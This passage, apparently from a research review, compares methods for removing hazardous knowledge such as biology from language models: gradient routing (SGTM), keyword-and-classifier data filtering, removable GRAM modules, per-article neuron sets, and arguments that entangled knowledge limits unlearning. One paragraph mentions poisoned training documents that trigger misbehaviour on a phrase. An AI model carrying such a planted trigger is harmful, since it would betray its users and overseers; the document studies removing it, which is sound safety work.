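The Wikipedia experiment is more relevant to hazardous knowledge than the bilingual test, which included nothing closely related to Spanish that removing it could damage. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled each article with only its highest-scoring topic, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain plenty of biology. A random tenth of the articles not labelled as biology counted as text to keep, and the rest were unlabelled.

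The adjacent subjects were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed the adjacent subjects. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the SGTM model, with other articles replacing the removed ones.

SGTM's loss on the adjacent set fell between those of the two filtered models, and its loss on biology was higher than either. To make the differences easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues converted them into computing power. They trained four ordinary models of different sizes, fitted a curve of the form

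loss = α × *C*^(−β)

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and read off how much an ordinary model would need to reach each loss. The table gives the shortfall relative to the full ordinary run, in per cent. A shortfall of 38 means that an ordinary model could have done as well with 62 per cent of the computing power.

| Model | Biology (higher is better) | Adjacent subjects (lower is better) | General knowledge (lower is better) |
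|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5 |

SGTM did much less damage to medicine, chemistry and environment than the strict filter, and it removed more biology. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the model learned some of the non-biology content in articles on those subjects, which the strict filter had discarded. The SGTM model also learned less biology from these articles than the weakly filtered model did.

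The weak filter did far less damage to the adjacent subjects than SGTM, and it already put the model 95 per cent behind on biology. The researchers argue for SGTM by comparing the models at equal loss on the adjacent set. If the weakly filtered run were stopped early, when it was no better at medicine than the finished SGTM model, it would still be better at biology. SGTM therefore doesn't just produce a worse model all round. A developer who cares mainly about medicine might still prefer the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues grant that filtering looks practical on these results, but expect it to do worse in the largest models, which can learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

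Some of the 38 per cent may reflect removal that the developer would want. The loss on an article about antibiotics covers its biology as well as its medicine, so a model without the biology will predict the whole article less well. The figure was 7 per cent even for the weak filter, because biology articles help a model with medicine. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used SGTM to vary how entangled biology was with other subjects. They suspect that SGTM reshapes adjacent articles more than other retained text because the adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology. A single average over three subjects can't show how much of what was lost is biology and how much is knowledge that a nurse or a chemist would miss.

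The damage also depends on how strictly the method confines the target. Shilov and colleagues tried versions that let biology text update some of the general weights, such as the second matrix of each MLP. These did less harm to the adjacent subjects but kept so much more biology that their overall trade-off was worse than either filter's. The original form of gradient routing ended training with losses about equal to those a weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through.

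With the strict version, the SGTM model was 85 per cent behind on biology even before ablation. The reserved weights were apparently too few, or learned too little without changes elsewhere, to hold most of what the model could have learned from the articles. Much of the removal therefore came from the model never learning the biology. That is fine for a developer who wants only the safe model. For developers who also want to give trusted users a version with the biology intact, the researchers tested a looser setting with 256 reserved units per layer. It cut the shortfall before ablation to 30 per cent. After ablation, the model was 88 per cent behind, somewhat less than with filtering.

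Two further checks support the main result. The higher loss on biology was spread over many tokens rather than concentrated in a few extreme ones, and fine-tuning restored the biology about as slowly as it did after strict filtering. Repeating the experiment with military articles as the target and history, biography and transport as the adjacent set gave much the same pattern.

### The price, and the small scale of the evidence

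SGTM reduced the Wikipedia model's general knowledge by as much as a 5 to 6 per cent cut in training compute would. The gap between SGTM and filtering is wider, because the filtered models were trained on general articles in the freed steps and ended up better at general knowledge than the ordinary model. Another reader of the forum post thought this would be decisive for leading AI companies, which care a great deal about performance. That reader thought the main attraction of gradient routing was that it can be used when labels are too incomplete for filtering. The bilingual results support this view, because SGTM's performance loss relative to filtering was largest with an accurate classifier and shrank as the classifier got worse.

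Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models are thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones. They used Spanish and Wikipedia biology as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and biology probably made up a larger share of the text than hazardous material does in real training data. They measured only loss, because models this small can't answer WMDP questions well enough for the scores to be informative. A higher loss on medical articles doesn't show which medical questions the model would now get wrong. Removal also can't stop someone from putting the missing information in the prompt.

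*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses two of these limits by applying a similar masking rule to much larger models. Jin and colleagues started with three fully trained mixture-of-experts models, including a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. In these models, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that were used more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts and general text only the old ones, while extra loss terms trained the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

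On the Qwen model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, and the MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2. Across the three models, 57 to 75 per cent of the MMLU decline came from ten biology and health subjects that are close to the target and make up 15 per cent of the questions.

A comparison on Intern-S2, another of the models, separates the effect of the removable experts from that of RMU. With RMU alone, the model scored 33.3 per cent on WMDP biology and 85.8 per cent on the ten adjacent subjects. With both, it scored 29.6 and 68.2 per cent. The other MMLU subjects differed by only one point. Moving hazardous biology into separate experts thus also moved a good deal of ordinary biology and medicine into them, and on these scores alone RMU looks more precise. Jin and colleagues argue that RMU only suppresses answers to the target questions, but recovery tests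 are needed to check this.

The experiment also supports the argument for starting early. On Intern-S2, the further training lowered the WMDP score from 83.4 to 79.4 per cent and deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3, so RMU accounted for the larger part of the reduction. With SGTM's gradient rule but no controls on routing, the score after deletion was 68.4. The rule controls where new learning is stored, but these models had learned biology long before the rule was applied, and most of that knowledge stayed in the old weights.

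## Leaving a subject out of training, and modules that imitate this

A model can't store a subject in weights that never learn from text about it. Data filtering is the simplest way to use this fact. The developer finds and deletes the documents that teach the target skill, then trains a new model on the rest. The result is close to what Yoon and colleagues mean by a model retrained without the forget set, so researchers often judge other methods by how closely they match it. Roland and colleagues regard a set of separately filtered models as the gold standard for giving different users different capabilities.

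Filtering spares neighbouring skills only as well as a classifier can sort the training text, and a filter usually keeps or deletes whole documents. If the developer deletes a review article on viral disease, the model loses the ordinary medicine in it, but if the developer keeps the article, the model learns any hazardous detail it contains. Shilov and colleagues' strict Wikipedia filter removed hardly more biology than their weak one but did far more damage to medicine and chemistry. A developer who filters too much or too little has to train another model to correct the mistake.

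### A word list, then a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to find out whether filtering could keep out the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. They were mainly interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and exercises.

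Their filter has two stages:

- **Word list.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The researchers kept 6,178 terms that are more typical of those papers than of general biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, which settles the matter for about 92 per cent of web documents.
- **Classifier.** A small language model called ModernBERT reads the remaining documents and estimates the probability that each contains the target knowledge. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents.

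They set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which deletes a document if any passage in it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being hazardous. They chose a low threshold because they preferred deleting too much to missing hazardous text. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together would delete only 0.94 per cent of the web documents.

The *strong filter* skips the classifier and deletes every document the word list catches, which was 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase and 9.36 per cent in the final phase. The *weak filter* does the same in the main phase but uses both stages in the final phase, where it deleted 4.96 per cent. Building and running the filter took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, even when both stages were used throughout.

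### How much harmless text the filter deletes

A filter's *recall* is the share of target documents that it deletes, and its *precision* is the share of deleted documents that are target documents. On the researchers' main test set, the word list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. They give neither figure for the classifier.

The test set contained 10,809 target documents and 19,521 harmless ones. The number of harmless documents deleted follows from the two percentages:

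target documents deleted = 0.982 × 10,809 ≈ 10,600

all documents deleted = 10,600 / 0.44 ≈ 24,100

harmless documents deleted ≈ 24,100 − 10,600 = 13,500

The word list therefore missed only about 200 target documents, but it deleted 69 per cent of the harmless ones.

That percentage doesn't apply directly to neighbouring subjects, because about a third of the harmless documents were web pages that the researchers had chosen from those the word list had already caught. The other 12,900 or so were mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them. Precision on this part of the test set was 58 per cent, and the same calculation gives about 6,900 deletions, or 53 per cent of the harmless documents. The word list probably deletes a larger share of documents on the most closely related subjects, since Li and colleagues had used keywords to keep papers on biosecurity topics out of the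 biology collection.

Precision also depends on how rare the target is. Target documents are much rarer in real web text than in the test set, so a larger share of the deletions are mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to label about 75,000 web documents that the word list had caught, and it labelled only about 8,500 (11 per cent) as containing target knowledge. The word list deleted about 35 million of the roughly 410 million documents for the main phase. If the labelled sample was typical, about 30 million of those deletions were mistakes.

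Many of these were not close to biology. Even the weak filter, with its classifier, deleted an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave. It also deleted an encyclopedia article on combining antibiotics and a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, which a medical student might well need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably make many such mistakes, and they did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data.

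### What the filtered models lost

Removing millions of harmless documents from the training data did little visible damage to the models. The table shows the accuracy of four models in per cent. The first WMDP column uses 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. For the second, the researchers compare the probability the model gives each answer when it sees that answer without the other options. Random guessing would score 25 per cent in both columns.

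| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

All three filters brought the second WMDP score close to chance. When the answer options were shown, the filtered models still scored about 10 points above chance.

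The weakly filtered model's higher general average is probably not a real benefit. It comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1 to 54.1. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0 for the unfiltered model and 59.2 for the weakly filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues elsewhere report a LAMBADA score of 51.9 for an unfiltered model, so scores on this test seem to vary by several points.

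The comparison between the strong and weak filters is more useful for judging the effect on related knowledge. In the final phase, the classifier let back in almost 4 million documents that the word list had caught. The model trained on them scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU and about the same on the two WMDP tests combined. A finer filter therefore seems to have preserved some general knowledge while removing the target knowledge about as well, although each row of the table is a single model and the differences are small.

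These averages barely reflect ordinary biology, since only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are close to the target. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, but they plotted the results without giving the numbers. They left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. They describe the effects on general tests as minor, but their claim of no apparent degradation covers only abilities outside biology. These results are weaker evidence about closely related knowledge than SUITE's shuttle questions provide for the Challenger disaster.

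O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts from the forget set. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, which suggests that they kept enough background to follow a scientific abstract. However, the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers.

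### One removable module per subject

A developer who wants to offer several versions of a model, some with virology and some without, would need a separate training run for each filtered version. Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) to get all the versions from one run. It adds a few small MLPs to every layer of the model, one for each specialised subject, beside the large *core* MLP that handles everything. The output of a layer's MLPs is

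output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + …

where *h* is the input, *E*₁ is the core MLP, and each of the other *E*s is the module for one subject. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. To remove virology, the developer sets its *m* to 0 in every layer, or deletes the module.

The developer labels each batch of training text as general or as belonging to one of the subjects. Two probabilities then control what learns from it:

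- On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch, while the core and the rest of the shared weights learn from it only with probability *p*_as, the *auxiliary spread*.
- On a batch of general text, the core always learns. With probability *p*_cr, the *core robustness*, one randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns from the batch.

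SGTM, by contrast, never updates the general weights on labelled target text. Roland and colleagues do so because specialised text also teaches things that are useful elsewhere. In a small model trained on children's stories, raising *p*_as from 0 to 1 improved the model's predictions on general stories and on the special topics it was meant to keep. But it also made the model much better at special topics whose modules had been switched off, so the removal was less complete.

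If the second probability, *p*_cr, is 0, the modules get no general text during training, and switching one on makes the model worse at such text. Setting it to 1 makes the core depend on having a module switched on, so it does badly without one. Middle values avoid both problems. In their tests on real data, the researchers used 0.5 for *p*_as and 0.2 for *p*_cr.

The main method compared with GRAM first trains a model on general text only, then freezes it and trains a separate LoRA for each specialised subject on a mixture of that subject and general text. Removing the LoRA restores exactly the filtered model, so neighbouring skills stay as filtering left them. But the frozen model can't learn from the specialised text, and a LoRA may be too small to learn a large subject.

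### Measuring performance in computing power

A rise of 0.1 nats can be a large loss in one subject and a small one in another, so Roland and colleagues convert losses into a *compute ratio*. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject about 100 times during training. They then fit a curve to these measurements:

*L*(*s*) = *A* × (*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

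where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants for that subject. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a loss ℓ:

*L*⁻¹(ℓ) = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/α) − *s*₀

The compute ratio of another model on that subject is then

compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(the model's loss) / *L*⁻¹(the baseline's final loss)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the baseline, and 0.5 means it is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. Small differences in loss change the ratio a lot because loss falls slowly late in training. If α is 0.1 and *s*₀ is zero, a model whose loss is 5 per cent higher than the baseline's has a ratio of 1.05^(−10), or about 0.61.

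A removed subject should have a low ratio, but even a perfect filter doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because a model trained without any virology papers can still predict most of the ordinary English in one. A filtered model's ratio is therefore a better reference point than zero.

The most complete figures come from the experiment with children's stories. Roland and colleagues chose four of 48 story topics, including alien encounters, as the special subjects and treated the other 44 as general text. The table shows averages over five versions of the model, one with no special topic and four with one special topic each. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied after training that makes the model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. DEMix is the older modular design described earlier, which has no shared core MLP.

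| Method | General stories (higher is better) | Special topics kept (higher is better) | Special topics removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRAs on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM came within two hundredths of filtering in every column. The LoRA method had a lower ratio on removed topics, but it was also worse at general stories, so part of that difference came from the model being weaker overall. DEMix did badly at everything because each of its modules had to learn basic English separately, mostly from very little text.

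In one example, the researchers gave the models the opening of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise. With the alien module on, the GRAM model wrote about a small glowing alien in his yard, and with the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. The robots suggest that a closely related idea survived. However, the score for general stories is an average over 44 topics, so it could hide damage to the few closest to aliens.

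### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on more realistic data. The general text was about 16 billion tokens: 83 per cent educational web pages, 15 per cent computer code and 1 per cent scientific papers from many fields. The four specialised subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an old and now fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had 40 million tokens, or a quarter of one per cent of the total. The model could learn what a scientific paper looks like from the general papers, so a high loss on virology papers would reflect missing knowledge of virology.

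GRAM and the LoRA method both nearly matched filtering on general text, the subjects they kept and the subjects they removed. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five versions, while the other two methods used no more computing power than one ordinary run. With the virology module switched on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98 in GRAM and 0.95 with a LoRA. As the researchers gradually turned a module up from 0 to 1, the model's ability in that subject rose steadily and its performance on general text hardly changed.

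GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four together. But adding up several LoRAs made the model worse at everything, including general text. Four GRAM modules therefore give 2⁴ = 16 usable versions of a model. Roland and colleagues point out that filtering would need 16 training runs to produce these versions. In the children's stories, they increased the number of modules from four to twenty. Performance on general stories stayed about the same, but removal became somewhat less complete.

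In a smaller comparison with 100-million-parameter models, the researchers swapped the module types, building GRAM's modules as LoRAs and the competitor's as small MLPs. This made little difference to either method's results. The training procedure seems to matter more than the type of module, although nobody has explained why GRAM's modules combine better.

### When half the labels are missing

All these results are for training data in which every piece of text is correctly labelled, and no large collection of web text meets that condition. Roland and colleagues therefore hid the labels of half the training data in a test with 400-million-parameter models. The filter and the LoRA method had to treat the unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran the core and all the modules on this text and updated them all.

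With all the specialised subjects removed, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the LoRA method. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99. The result agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that gradient routing loses less than filtering when a classifier misses target text. They attribute this to absorption.

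Real labelling mistakes would probably hurt GRAM more than this test did, because the researchers hid the labels without regard to what the text said. A real classifier makes most of its mistakes on borderline documents, such as a medical article with a few paragraphs of virology. These documents matter most for separating closely related subjects, and a module trained mainly on clear cases might not absorb them as well. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors among the questions they want to study next. They also tested only the version with every module removed, so the results don't show how well the model could keep one specialised subject while losing another.

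### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the separation holds in larger models, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. They compared versions that keep virology and remove the other three subjects. GRAM and the LoRA method gave results close to those of filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while the ratio on general text stayed close to 1.

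The researchers offer a plausible explanation. A small model improves on a nuclear physics paper mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model already predicts English well, so more of its improvement comes from learning physics, which a filtered model is not trained on. But the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. In absolute terms, the larger filtered models are still better than the smaller ones at the subjects removed from their training data.

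Shilov and colleagues worried that the largest models might learn a lot from the few documents a filter misses. The trend also leaves this question open, because the data in the scaling runs had complete labels, so there were no missed documents.

The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because each method was run only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion. GRAM's 5-billion-parameter model was also suspiciously good at virology. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches, which made the virology module learn more than intended. They have not applied GRAM to any of Anthropic's production models, and they do not know how it would interact with the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

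### How close the neighbours were

Most of the pairs in the 800-million-parameter test are only distantly related. Virology has little in common with the average educational web page, and not much more with nuclear physics or Lisp. Some of the web pages must have covered medicine and ordinary biology, but these were included in a single score for general text. A model that had become much worse at immunology could still have had a ratio near 1.

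Lisp and the other programming languages are a much closer pair. They share ideas such as loops, functions and recursion, so a model that knows Python already knows some of what it needs for Lisp. This is the nearest the experiment comes to removing German while keeping Dutch. Roland and colleagues don't report a separate score for the other languages either. Code makes up 15 per cent of the general text, so web pages would dilute the effect of any damage to code on the general-text score.

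The cybersecurity set has a different problem. It included papers on computer networks and operating systems as well as security and cryptography, so removing the module also removes some of what a network engineer would consider neighbouring skills. A harder test would have put those papers in the general text and measured how well the model handled them after the module was removed.

Roland and colleagues offer a little evidence about closer neighbours. They looked at which words in a few sample sentences became harder to predict after removal. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, these included "viral", "latency" and "expression", while grammatical and everyday words were almost unaffected. The removal largely spared language in general, but it may have affected ordinary genetics, since "expression" is a term from that field. The researchers also picked the sentences to illustrate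 the effect.

The design gives neighbouring skills some protection, because the general text trains the core directly and the core stays in place whichever modules are removed. A neighbouring skill can lose only what the model would have learned about it from the specialised text, and filtering out that text would cause the same loss. Roland and colleagues write, however, that clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method" where the target overlaps substantially with skills worth keeping.

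### Removing one article at a time

Developers can divide training text much more finely by source than by subject. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model, called a NULL, on about six million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable.

Six million modules would be far too many, so the articles share neurons. Each MLP has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article's title determines a fixed, random-looking set of 100 neurons from the pool, and only those pool neurons are on when the model trains on that article. Any two articles share an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 pool neurons. To remove an article, the developer stops using its set. In their tests, Ghosal and colleagues switched to the set for the most similar other article.

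The separation in this method comes from interference, without blocking gradients or labeling a fact as belonging to one article. Every article updates the always-on neurons, so updates from other articles keep disturbing a fact that appears in only one. Only about 75,000 of the six million articles use each of the article's own 100 neurons, so the fact settles in those neurons first. Once the model can predict the fact, the always-on neurons have little left to learn from it. A fact that many articles repeat keeps reaching the always-on neurons and stays there.

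Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions. They divided the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, and counted a fact as known if the result was above 1. After they switched off an article's neurons, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article, but its results on facts that other articles also contained hardly changed. The model closely matched one retrained without the target articles. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the target ones.

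This is a stricter test of neighbours than any in the GRAM experiments, because the retained facts came from the same articles or from very similar ones. General ability was also largely preserved, with an average of 56.0 per cent on four standard tests compared with 55.5 for an ordinary model of the same size. But the test counts a fact as a neighbour if other articles repeat it, whether or not it is harmless. Removing an article therefore also removes harmless facts found only there, and leaves hazardous facts that appear in other articles.

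The method is therefore better suited to handling a copyright or privacy request than to removing virology, which is spread over many documents. Ghosal and colleagues also tried larger units, treating the seven Harry Potter books as one source and dividing general web text into 5,000 groups by topic. With the books' neurons turned off, the model predicted the books about as badly as a model that had never trained on them. They did not report whether this affected its knowledge of other fantasy novels.

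In both cases, the researchers removed a source that they had defined before training. Neither case shows how to handle a request that doesn't match the predefined sources. A developer could group all virology papers into one source, but would need a classifier to find them, and any neighbouring texts it mistook for virology would again be removed too.

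## Whether shared knowledge sets a limit

Even a perfect filter on training data can reduce a model's knowledge outside the target. If virology papers also contain some immunology, a model trained without them will know less immunology. Sceptics suspect that every method faces a limit of this kind, because a hazardous skill and closely related harmless ones may depend on the same knowledge.

### The argument, premise by premise

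The sceptical argument has four steps:

- A target skill and its closest neighbours rest on common knowledge.
- Removing the common knowledge harms the neighbours as well as the target.
- Leaving it in place lets the model rebuild the target from what remains.
- So for some pairs of skills, no method can remove one and leave the other intact.

According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), harmless and hazardous requests in the same field use the same technical terms and sentence patterns, so a model's early and middle layers represent them in much the same way. Their representations diverge mainly in the deeper layers. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists dual-use knowledge as one of the main reasons unlearning can't be a complete solution for safety.

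The harm to neighbours has a simple geometry if the developer takes one small training step. Let *g*_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set, *g*_r the gradient of the loss on the retain set, and θ the angle between them. A step at right angles to *g*_r leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. The most that such a step, of length *R*, can add to the forget loss is about

*R* × ‖*g*_f‖ × sin θ

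If the gradients for the forget and retain sets are at right angles, protecting the retain set doesn't reduce forgetting. At an angle of 10 degrees, the protected step achieves only 17 per cent of the forgetting that an unrestricted step would, and at zero degrees it achieves none. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a condition under which no single step can reach a required amount of forgetting without making the model worse on the retain set. The clearest case is when the two sets are identical. But gradients change during training, so taking many steps may avoid some of the damage that a single step can't.

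*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) illustrates how a model could recover a forgotten fact. A model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, so it can deduce the missing fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines unlearning as *deep* if the target fact doesn't follow, under a given set of rules, from the facts the model still has, and as *superficial* if the model has lost the target fact but could still deduce it.

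A model made to forget that Ben's mother is Ann can probably still work it out if it knows that Ben's father is Carl and that Carl's wife is Ann. The developer therefore has to remove one of those facts too, although both may be harmless. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding the set of facts whose removal blocks every such inference while losing the least other knowledge. When facts are logically connected in this way, the model must lose some related knowledge, but possibly only one extra fact.

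The same worry applies to whole subjects, such as high-school chemistry, an example from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A model that reasons better can rebuild more of the removed knowledge, so the problem probably grows as models improve. It hardly arises for a phone number, which can't be worked out from other facts.

### A lower bound for image generators

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) state the sceptical argument mathematically. They ask whether a model that generates images from text prompts can lose the ability to draw horses but still draw donkeys.

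They record the model's internal activations at one layer for many prompts. The activations from prompts that produce a horse form a region, and so do those from prompts that produce a donkey. The *entanglement coefficient* κ is the share of the target concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Their estimates range from 0.27 for castles to 0.89 for dogs, with horses at 0.81.

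The proof assumes that moving the activations by a distance *d* changes the probability of drawing a horse by at most *L* × *d*. To bring that probability down from about 1 to a small value ε, the activations must then move by at least (1 − ε)/*L*. Since a share κ of the region also serves other concepts, those are disturbed too. Wang and colleagues conclude that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / *L*

where γ is how far activations move, on average, for prompts about other concepts. With the same ε and *L*, the minimum disturbance is three times as large for horses as for castles. It is zero only if there is no overlap or no removal.

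The proof also depends heavily on the assumption that successful removal moves the activations of every prompt in the horse region, including any donkey prompt that falls there. A model might still use information in other layers to tell that donkey prompt from a horse prompt. If hazardous and harmless requests diverge mainly in the deeper layers of a language model, overlap in an earlier layer doesn't settle whether an edit can separate them. Wang and colleagues report experimental support for their assumptions in image models, and acknowledge that one layer doesn't determine the result by itself.

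They also tested thirteen removal methods on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. None removed the target thoroughly while preserving neighbouring concepts well. STEREO, one of the most thorough, almost eliminated the target even when prompts only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a jockey at a racetrack. But it scored only 18 out of 100 for still drawing neighbouring concepts. SEOT scored 85 on neighbouring concepts, but about a quarter of the indirect prompts still produced the target.

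STEREO's score for neighbours fell as overlap rose, from 32 for castles to 2 for dogs. This fits the theory, but 32 is very low for a concept with as little overlap as castles, so much of the damage probably came from the method itself. Some of the listed neighbours are also examples of the concept being removed. The neighbours for dogs include puppies and labradors, and mares alone account for an overlap of 0.78 for horses. A developer who wants to remove horses would presumably want to remove mares too. Donkeys are a fairer test, and STEREO ruined them in the paper's example.

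### What a retrained model would lose

Yoon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They define unlearning as matching a retrained model, so the unlearned model must also lose any ability it gained from the forget set that the retrained model would lack. They call such an ability a *derived capability*.

Their main example is a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model gets better at mathematics in general, including problems unlike those in the training data. If the company later has to make the model unlearn the data, the model's general mathematical ability has to fall to what it would have been without that data, so making it refuse those problems isn't enough.

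The same rule is useful when the derived capability is harmful. Someone may plant a few poisoned documents in the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. Successfully unlearning those documents should remove the misbehaviour as well as the memory of their text. Under the same rule, the unlearned model should keep any skill that the retrained model would still learn from other documents.

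By this standard, some of what developers call collateral damage is a correct result. A model that learned part of its immunology only from the virology papers in the forget set should lose that part. Filtered models give an idea of how large this loss is. Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered Wikipedia model, which never trained on the articles labelled as biology, was 7 per cent behind on medicine, chemistry and environment.

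Under this argument, keeping more than that isn't unlearning in the strict sense. The argument doesn't rule it out, though, and Yoon and colleagues accept that it can still be a useful aim. A developer who only wants to make hazardous virology unavailable has no reason to give up immunology just because the model learned both from the same papers. This is why GRAM's shared weights learn from specialised text.

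### Removing only what is specific to the target

Sceptics argue that a model can rebuild the removed capability from whatever knowledge remains. The usual reply is that a developer can keep the shared knowledge and remove only the details specific to the target. A model needs both general chemistry and particular details to make a dangerous substance, for example, and removing those details may be enough.

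The filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues support this. Their filtered models had learned from plenty of ordinary science, but evidently not enough to work out the answers to WMDP's biology questions when the options were hidden. However, these models had 6.9 billion parameters and answered directly, and a much stronger model with time to reason might do better.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) divides a forget set into facts the model had memorised and facts it had never been trained on. During gradient ascent, the gradient on memorised facts overlapped little with the gradient on the retain set. Nearly all the damage came from trying to remove facts the model hadn't been trained on. Those updates had no stored facts to erase, so they presumably changed the model's general language ability instead. A broad forget set can therefore make two bodies of knowledge look more entangled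 than they are.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that some of the damage from unlearning is avoidable. It compares retraining with unlearning one example by gradient ascent in a simple linear model. The extra loss on another example is proportional to the square of the overlap, or dot product, between the two. If all examples have length 1, an overlap of 0.9 gives 81 times as much extra loss as an overlap of 0.1. Gradient ascent therefore does the most damage to the closest neighbours, and retraining would have avoided this extra loss.

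Separation also comes in degrees, and the evidence doesn't suggest a sharp line between separable and inseparable pairs. *PreUnlearn* measured damage at three distances from the forget set and found that it shrank with distance in every combination of model and method. When gradient ascent removed each of 100 forget sets from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the worst removal did a little over twice as much damage as the mildest. At similar distances, some subjects were also more easily harmed than others.

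The replies are weakest when harmful and harmless uses rely on the same knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (2026) builds a benchmark from concepts that have both uses, including techniques in cybersecurity and biochemistry, with harmful and harmless examples of each. The paper aims to prevent the harmful application and keep the concept. This aim is sensible, but adopting it largely means accepting the sceptic's point, since the knowledge stays in the model and only its use changes.

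### Six models with different amounts of entanglement

Until recently, nobody had directly tested whether entanglement causes collateral damage. Earlier studies compared different forget sets or unlearning methods on the same model. If a forget set that overlaps more with the retain set does more harm, the cause could be the overlap or something else about the text. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed and varied the model.

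They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text, with biology as the target and medicine, chemistry and environment as the adjacent set. Each model was trained normally at first, then with SGTM, which confines biology to reserved weights, for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the steps. They put the SGTM steps last because, had the steps been scattered through training, absorption would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages. They used SGTM only to vary how entangled biology was with everything else, and did not ablate the reserved weights at the end.

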